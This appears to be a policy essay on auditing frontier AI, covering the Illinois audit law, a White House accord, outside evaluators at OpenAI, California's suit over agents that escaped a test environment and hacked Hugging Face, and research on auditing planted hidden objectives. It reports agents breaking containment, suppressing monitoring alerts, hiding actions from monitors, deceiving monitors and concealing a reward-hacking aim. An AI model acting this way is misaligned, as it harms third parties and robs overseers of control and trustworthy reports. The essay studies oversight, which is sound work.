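Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company is liable for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, skipping the audit, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, but not for having a poor framework.

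### A weak safeguard, faithfully applied

Suppose a developer states in its framework that once a model can give serious help with biological weapons, a filter will block any message containing one of 200 listed terms, and that staff will update the list every year. The developer runs the filter on every message and updates the list on time, but the filter is nearly useless because users can get round it by misspelling a term or describing it instead.

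The auditor reads the framework, inspects the filter's settings, samples the logs and confirms the date of the last update. If everything matches, the auditor must report that the developer has substantially complied. There is no deviation to explain, and the recommendations the act calls for concern "ensuring compliance", which the developer has already done. The internal controls may also be excellent. A member of the public who read the summary would see a clean audit of a company whose main protection against biological weapons does not work. The Nimrod's auditors made a similar mistake when they checked whether people had followed the procedure.

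Two of the ten topics might expose the problem. One is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and the other is how it uses third parties to assess the "effectiveness of mitigations". How much these topics achieve depends on what the developer writes under them, as three invented entries for the second topic show.

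| What the developer wrote about outside testing | What it did | What the auditor would probably report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It may consult outside experts where appropriate | It consulted nobody | No deviation |
| Outside experts will test every safeguard before release | The experts beat the filter in an hour, and the company filed their report | No deviation, though the auditor has now read that the filter fails |
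| Outside experts will test every safeguard, and the company will fix serious failures before release | The company released the model without fixing the filter | A material deviation, for which the attorney general could seek a fine |

The first row is open to dispute. Illinois could argue that a framework describing how a company uses third parties implies that the company uses some. The company would answer that the act requires it to describe its approach, which it has done. No court has settled this, and the duty does not begin until 2028.

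The ban on misleading statements is a better route because it is part of the section that the auditor examines. In the second row, if the company's public report called the filter effective after the experts had beaten it, the auditor could report a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could hardly claim good faith, because it had the experts' findings on file. A company that had never tested the filter would have a stronger defence, since it might honestly believe what it said, although the state could still argue that the belief was unreasonable. A careless company therefore has some reason not to test its filter.

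SB 1047 would have dealt with the filter more directly. The state could have argued that a list of 200 terms fell short of reasonable care, and the bill would have made it relevant whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models. The yearly statement would also have had to assess the risk that the filter was not enough. An executive could have written something bland, but the attorney general could have compared the signed statement with the company's own test results.

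A goal-based promise can pass the same kind of audit. If an xAI model stayed just under the company's lax limit on dishonesty, an auditor would have to report full compliance. As with the filter, the weakness is that the company sets the standard. Some of the frameworks METR compared had no capability thresholds. The new laws require large developers to address thresholds, which may improve the weakest frameworks, but they do not require the thresholds to be strict.

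The fines also encourage vague frameworks, as Coglianese and Lazer's work on planning rules would predict, because the first row's wording carries almost no risk of a penalty. SB 1047's requirement for objective and detailed protocols would have addressed this directly, but neither California nor Illinois has since adopted it.

The fines may be too small to make companies care much either way. For a developer that just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, a first fine could reach 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. At $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.005 per cent. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model trained with $100 million of compute could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm, and up to $30 million for a later one. Publicity may influence companies more than the fines, because customers and insurers can read the redacted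 audit reports. They would learn most if an auditor, after confirming that a company ran its filter exactly as promised, also reported whether the filter works, which the act does not require.

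## The White House Accord, outside evaluators and board committees

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives promised audits that no law yet required of them. Illinois's governor had signed an audit law less than three months earlier, but the first audits under it are not due until 2028. The accord's title does not limit it to superhuman systems. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

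The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". In *‘This is a start’*, Stan (2026) relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of the AI developer Meta, pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, also traces the idea to that dinner, citing an unnamed source. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the White House meeting but did not sign.

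### The four layers

In the White House Accord, the companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes most of the accord's wording.

| Layer | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Controls | To keep watch over what its models can do and over their alignment, both in training and after release, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking into systems |
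| 2. Internal team | To ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that staff fix any problems |
| 3. Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" |
| 4. Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

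The first layer mentions alignment, or how well a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. It also includes a promise about results, that models will not hack. Outsiders have a fair chance of catching a company that breaks this promise, because the victim may notice.

The second and third layers cover the company's controls instead of the model. An auditor following their wording would ask whether the company's alignment monitoring ran during every training run, whether staff read the alerts, and what they did about them, rather than whether the model is aligned. These are questions about records, and a company could answer them all well even if its monitoring missed the behaviour that mattered.

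### What "operating as intended" means to an auditor

The phrase closely follows the language of financial auditing. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion. The act also created a board to set standards for auditors. Under the board's standard on these controls, auditors test a control's design by checking whether it would prevent or detect serious errors if people carried it out as prescribed. They test its operation by checking whether it is "operating as designed" and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so.

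Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. The control operates as designed if two managers approve every such payment. The design is still poor if an employee can avoid the rule by splitting a $15,000 payment into two smaller ones.

Financial auditors have to assess both the design and the operation of a control. The accord's wording clearly covers operation, but it covers design only if "intended" refers to a control's purpose as well as its settings. The weak filter in the Illinois example would pass on the narrow reading, because it blocks the terms on its list, but fail on the broader one. The accord does not specify which reading applies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and set standards. The companies will therefore have a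 large say in whether their auditors assess design as well as operation.

Auditors usually use samples to test whether a control works in practice, but sampling works less well for this kind of danger. Suppose an auditor draws 25 approvals at random from a year's log and finds them all in order. If one approval in nine had been faulty, the sample would still have come back clean about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly sure only that fewer than about 11 per cent were faulty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 approvals, all of them clean.

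A modest error rate in payments is often tolerable because most errors are small and an auditor can estimate their total. But a thief needs only one faulty approval to copy a model's weights, and a model trying to escape a monitor needs only one gap. Both would search for such weaknesses, and a random sample doesn't measure how easy they are to find.

### What directors can do with a report

A company's board can do more with an audit report than almost any outsider can. It can delay a release, replace an executive or pay for a second opinion. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at a trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign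 that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that the public has few details about when and why the delays happened. It also doubts that the nonprofit supervises the company independently enough.

Directors also have a legal reason to want documents. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *Caremark* decision of 1996 established that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. Directors can also be liable if they knowingly ignore its warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's claim proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no minutes of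 such discussions. The company's compliance with some food safety regulations did not excuse the directors.

Judges in these cases look for evidence that directors tried to oversee a danger, without deciding whether better oversight would have kept bacteria out of Blue Bell's ice cream. The accord's fourth layer would give directors most of what the Blue Bell board lacked. A director who had only accepted the safety staff's word that a model had good aims would have much less evidence to show a court.

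This incentive does not always favour restraints, however. If an outside evaluator reported to the committee that a model had tried to get round its monitors, the directors would have a warning on file and could be liable for ignoring it. A court would need to know only what the directors had read and what they did next, without settling what the model was aiming at. Directors' duties could therefore give some legal force to evidence about a model's goals, although shareholders seldom win such cases. A nervous board might avoid commissioning such tests, and the accord does little to stop this, because its description of the outsider's job mentions only the controls.

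### Levels of assurance

The accord does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident people can be in an audit's findings. The paper has more than forty authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which later signed agreements with OpenAI. Not every author endorsed every claim in it.

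At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the peak of current practice in AI and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. An AAL-1 audit might find a dangerous ability in the version of a model that the company supplied, but it could easily miss a difference between that version and the one the company's own staff use.

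AAL-2 requires auditors to see more of the company's unpublished information, rely less on its statements, and assess risks across the whole organisation. They could discover that a safety team lacks the authority to stop a release, or that an unreleased model runs inside the company with weak monitoring. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

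AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits rely progressively less on trust and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. The paper describes both levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible" and recommends research and early pilots to change that.

Even AAL-4 would leave a gap for goal-based claims, because the scale grades how far an auditor can trust the company. A developer could open every file, answer every question honestly and still be wrong about its own model, if the model had learned to hide something or the training method had an undiscovered weakness. The paper does include unintended behaviour, such as a system pursuing the wrong goal, in an audit's scope, but the scale does not by itself measure how well anyone understands the model.

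Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, since companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and continuous automated checks for the rest. A yearly audit like Illinois's suits the slow-moving matters much better than those that change quickly.

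Time also limits evaluators. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated a serious security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, their three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor in this position has to rely partly on some AI systems when vouching for others.

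### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testing was not new. OpenAI has given independent teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered scheming, deception and undermining oversight. But outsiders usually got access to a model only shortly before its release, which was too late to examine how training shaped it or what it did while only employees were using it.

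On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a laboratory with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day. OpenAI had already tried a version of this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. The two had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, worked under escort and used devices that never left the premises.

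The evaluators found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

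On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table combines the accounts in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Organisation | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
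| METR | Dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; separately, whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how the company uses the results to decide on a release |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour |

All four agreements deal at least partly with alignment. This counts against a simple form of the checkability thesis, in which institutions limit themselves to restraints on a model because outsiders cannot examine its goals. OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", though an audit of its access rules and logs would probably have met that commitment.

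Apollo's agreement shows how evaluators can turn a claim about goals into something they can test. According to Apollo's terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, a team of six will spend four months on four claims:

- training did not incentivise subversion;
- strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
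- reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Researchers can check the first claim by examining whether a model scored better in training when it evaded a rule. The third is about the past, so they can search records for counterexamples. The fourth concerns OpenAI's monitoring, so it is closer to a restraint-based claim. None of the four is a claim that the model does not want to subvert its developers. A model could satisfy the first three and still want to if it had never seen a good opportunity, and then the fourth would matter most.

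OpenAI has asked for the examination even though nobody yet claims to have a test of models' goals that auditors trust. The agreements therefore also do not quite fit the prediction that institutions will accept goal-based claims once such a test exists. A better explanation is that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, which made questions about what models try to do more pressing. Breaking the Illinois act can cost a company money, but neither the accord nor the published terms of these agreements set a penalty for a bad result.

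### Who controls the evidence

The published terms leave OpenAI considerable control. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models that the researchers can question. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can propose employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

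Apollo can publish its own conclusions in two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's pilot. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the researchers can establish it independently, although they can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Four months from the signing would end in mid-March 2027, but Apollo has not given a starting date.

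OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, when it called for access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones concluded that the assessments are not truly independent. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators themselves published most of the terms the magazine criticised. thezvi thought well of all four organisations and the questions they will ask, but judged that the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

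Companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could pass trade secrets to a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under strict confidentiality agreements. This would protect trade secrets without letting the company decide which findings the public can assess.

Goodfire raises a different problem because it will help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a public company's auditor from also keeping its books, because nobody audits their own work impartially. Goodfire's work could be very useful, perhaps more useful than an audit, but it is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's, so a good report from Goodfire on a model it had helped to correct would deserve less weight.

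Money can compromise an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient firm. They also call for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and for alternatives to payment by the audited company. But an evaluator who takes no fee may still need the company's permission to study its next model. That permission can matter more to the evaluator than a fee, and evaluators know this even if the company makes no threats.

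As one remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California has moved in this direction with laws, signed in October 2026, that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A shortage of qualified people will make any such body's job harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If an accreditor withdrew accreditation from one of them, companies might struggle to find a replacement.

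### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the summer's most serious incident. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

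Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Apollo's fourth claim concerns that ability.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that it had not punished anyone for raising safety concerns, and that it remained committed to outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both versions. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider tell which is right. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following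 month, although it is narrower than METR wanted.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be warier of evaluators. The three warned in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Outsiders may learn most quickly from employees that a log is incomplete or that a test excluded an awkward result. OpenAI will select the people whom Apollo interviews, and those people will know what happened to Korbak. The committee is best placed to reassure employees, because the accord makes a company's independent directors responsible for hearing from both its staff and its outside evaluators.

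## The Hugging Face breach and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left a research environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents in their own tests. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose such breakouts, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

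On 16 November, the day OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside evaluators, California became the first state to sue the company over the attacks. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations, but the way its lawyers framed the case helps explain why institutions prefer claims about restraints.

### The two claims

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws that are much older than advanced AI.

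The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

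Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. According to the state, OpenAI had assured the public that these experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

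The state also cites other incidents, involving databases of code, public information websites and Australian government websites. In one, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control or how many tests it ran.

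Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications. OpenAI's public statements could therefore lead to much larger penalties than its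 agents' actions.

Bonta listed only the two older laws on the complaint's title page and did not mention SB 53 in its opening paragraphs. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is close to breaking a published framework. The attack itself fits SB 53 less well, because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury.

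The case is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on Bonta's accusations when he filed. He repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### OpenAI's reply

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to target his company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic,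 so he may sue other companies too.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. It also says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

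Pusateri called the problem "misaligned model activity", while Bonta called it missing safeguards. Misaligned goals would be a research problem that the whole industry shares, whereas missing safeguards would mean that OpenAI failed to do something it knew how to do. Bonta chose his description deliberately, saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

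### Why a failed restraint is easy to plead

Early in a lawsuit, a judge usually asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law. California can describe its facts without a theory of what the agents wanted. OpenAI tested the agents in an environment that was supposed to contain them, but they reached another company's computers. OpenAI had told the public that it kept such tests under strict control, so a judge can compare that assurance with what happened.

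The breach is also easier to prove because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face had its own reason to find out who had entered its systems, so the state does not have to rely only on OpenAI's records. OpenAI would have more control over the evidence if an agent had tried to leave the test environment and failed.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The law can cover statements about how a company works as well as what it sells. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held that false advertising law could apply to Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled before a trial established whether the statements were false.

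OpenAI can still argue that nobody took its assurances as a guarantee, because it had warned the public about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings also help the state show that the company knew of the danger. The exact wording of each statement will matter.

The nuisance claim does not require a misleading statement, but it raises harder questions about what was reasonable. In 2017, a California appeal court held three paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That probably explains why Bonta repeatedly alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" tested dangerous models. He would also have to persuade a court that the testing was unreasonable despite its benefits, and an expert for OpenAI could argue that developers can only learn to control dangerous models by testing them.

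California does allege, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press, that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, conceal their misbehaviour and "attempt to deceive monitors". But it uses these tendencies to argue that OpenAI knew it needed strong restraints. A court could accept that the models often behave this way without deciding why.

A suit like this could make companies more careful about what they say as well as what they do. If a company never describes its test environment, the state has no assurance to compare with a breach, and if it does not count its losses of control, it cannot admit to 80 of them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents under which it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". Its lawyers may now see that commitment as a legal risk. The nuisance claim somewhat reduces the incentive to say less, because a company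 cannot avoid that claim by staying silent.

### The same breach as a claim about goals

If California had alleged that OpenAI trained models with bad goals and told the public the goals were good, the state would have had to prove quite different things.

| What the state would need | Failed restraint | Bad goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A standard | The test environment was supposed to contain the agents | A statement of what the models should have aimed at, precise enough for a court to apply |
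| A breach | The agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Proof that the models' aims caused the attack |
| A public assurance | OpenAI said it tested under strict control | A promise about the models' aims that evidence could show to be false |
| Knowledge | OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs | Results from a reliable test of goals, obtained before the attack |
| A remedy | Monitoring and secure test environments | A training method that would change the aims, and a way to confirm that it had |

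The attack alone would not show what the models were aiming at. An agent might break into a company's systems to get a high score, without caring how it got one. It might misunderstand its instructions, or believe that the other company was part of the exercise. Or it might want access to more computers for some purpose of its own. These explanations call for different remedies, and the first three seem less alarming than the last, but all of them could produce the same entries in Hugging Face's logs.

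The court would also have to decide which models' or agents' goals were at issue. OpenAI has said the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that it had not released. Hundreds of agents worked together, and some may have joined only because others had already started.

Researchers might offer evidence from a model's written reasoning or internal activity, but California's courts are cautious about new scientific techniques. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the state's supreme court reversed a conviction that relied on "voiceprints" because the prosecution had not properly shown that scientists generally accepted the method. A judge applying the same rule to a technique for reading a model's goals would want to know how often it is wrong and whether researchers who did not invent it trust it.

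Courts routinely judge people's goals. A jury can convict a burglar of intending to steal because jurors know a good deal about why people break into houses. They have much less reason to trust their guesses about a model's goals. Jurors can also learn something about a burglar from his past, but a model's past is a less reliable guide because its developer can change its tendencies by retraining it.

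A lawyer could avoid most of these problems by suing over the model's behaviour. California's product liability law allows this for defective designs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Someone suing over a released model could argue that a tendency to attack other people's computers is a defect, whatever its source. The argument fits the July attack less well because the attack came from an internal experiment rather than a product OpenAI had sold.

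A court can also check some promises about a model's behaviour, such as xAI's limit on dishonest answers in a particular test. If OpenAI had promised that its models would try to leave a test environment in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, the state could have repeated the trials.

So courts could probably punish some failures of a model's goals once it has acted on them. They would struggle with a model that has bad goals but has so far behaved well, which is the case that most worries people who accept the Friendly AI doctrine.

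### Two readings of the breach

Supporters of the doctrine can read the breach as early confirmation. They expected restraints to fail against superhuman systems, and they particularly distrust restraints on the models themselves. In the breach, restraints of that kind failed against systems that most people would not call superhuman. OpenAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, said that capable agents without proper safeguards can "work around technical controls" and act together through unapproved channels. It also reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and later published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

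On the other reading, OpenAI used a bad test environment and should build a better one. California takes this view, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". OpenAI has since promised more isolated environments. Other companies may have similar weaknesses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many of them mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or use prompts to restrain them. A prompt is a very weak restraint because the model can ignore it. The failure of such measures is weak evidence about what a carefully isolated system can do.

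The incidents at other companies fit either reading. Laboratories with quite different restraints might all have failed because capable models are hard to contain. But if they all relied on the same weak methods, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

It is also hard to tell from the attack whether the agents were superhuman. They outdid their overseers for about two and a half days, but if California is right, OpenAI was overseeing them badly, and a fairly ordinary system can defeat overseers who ignore warning signs.

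The breach does not support relying on goals either. OpenAI could not count on its models to stay where it had put them when a way out existed, which shows that its methods for shaping their goals did not work well enough. A supporter of the doctrine would reply that this is why developers should get the goals right first, but the doctrine does not provide a better method for doing so.

A verdict would not settle which reading is right. To win, California probably needs to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this general kind of harm, rather than the particular route the agents took. Yudkowsky would also have called an escape foreseeable, much as a weaker chess player can foresee losing without foreseeing the moves. But engineers can fix a weakness in advance only if they can foresee that weakness. The parties have little reason to explore this difference, because California wants the attack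 to look like ordinary carelessness, while OpenAI would rather treat it as a difficulty that every developer faces.

### Evidence that would separate them

Knowing what caused the 80 incidents would help most. If nearly all came from faults that a competent security engineer would have found beforehand, such as a wrong setting or an unwatched monitor, that would favour the engineering explanation. If many came from routes that good engineers had looked for and missed, the argument about unlisted routes would start to apply to present systems.

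Developers could test this by giving skilled human testers the same environment and the same time as the agents. If the humans find every route the agents find, human testing is still a fair guide to what the agents might try. It would be worrying if the agents regularly found routes the humans missed, especially if the number grew with each new model.

A second kind of test would vary the model and the environment separately. OpenAI is improving its safeguards while its models become more capable, so the number of incidents alone cannot show how much either change matters. The figures below are invented and give the number of escapes per 1,000 test runs.

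| | Old environment | Repaired environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The July models | 8 | 0 |
| A more capable model, if the repair is enough | 20 | 0 |
| A more capable model, if it is not | 20 | 15 |

The first row fits both explanations, since even a supporter of the doctrine would expect better restraints to hold weaker systems. The useful result is the one for the more capable model in the repaired environment. Fifteen escapes would suggest that the repair had only removed the routes the July models used. No escapes would be good evidence that restraints can keep up with that increase in capability, though it could not show that they would keep up with the next increase.

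The counts also have to be complete. An escape that a model hid would be missing from the table, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from the victim. So it matters who noticed each of the 80 incidents. If OpenAI's monitors caught most of them promptly, its count is probably close to the true number. If outsiders noticed most of them, there are probably others that nobody has noticed, and a fall in the count after the repairs would be much weaker evidence that the repairs worked.

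OpenAI holds most of this evidence, and the lawsuit may make some of it public. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Bonta's lawyers will want records that show carelessness, but the same records could show how the agents got out, who noticed, and what earlier tests had found. If OpenAI settles before trial, much of this evidence may never become public.

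## Audits that test a model's goals

The checkability thesis assumes that outsiders can check restraints but not goals. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether outsiders can check goals by training models to have hidden aims and asking auditors to find them. Developers also run alignment tests on their own models before release, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model that did badly on them.

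### A model with a planted aim

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their experiment relies on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. A separate program called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the reward model has a flaw, such as overrating long answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

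The researchers invented dozens of quirks for reward models, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained a model on made-up documents that described the quirks as fact, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the rest, which it had only read about. It had apparently learned a general aim, to produce whatever it expected reward models to rate highly, even if that made the answer worse for the user. The researchers then trained it not to disclose this aim.

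Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer can, and did not find it. The successful teams provoked odd behaviour, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that separates a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The training data included the documents about the invented quirks, so a team that found those documents could read most of the answer in them.

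Auditors can sometimes check a model's goals, but their success depends heavily on their access to the model. The Illinois act does not mention such access, so an auditor working under it might be in a worse position than the team that failed.

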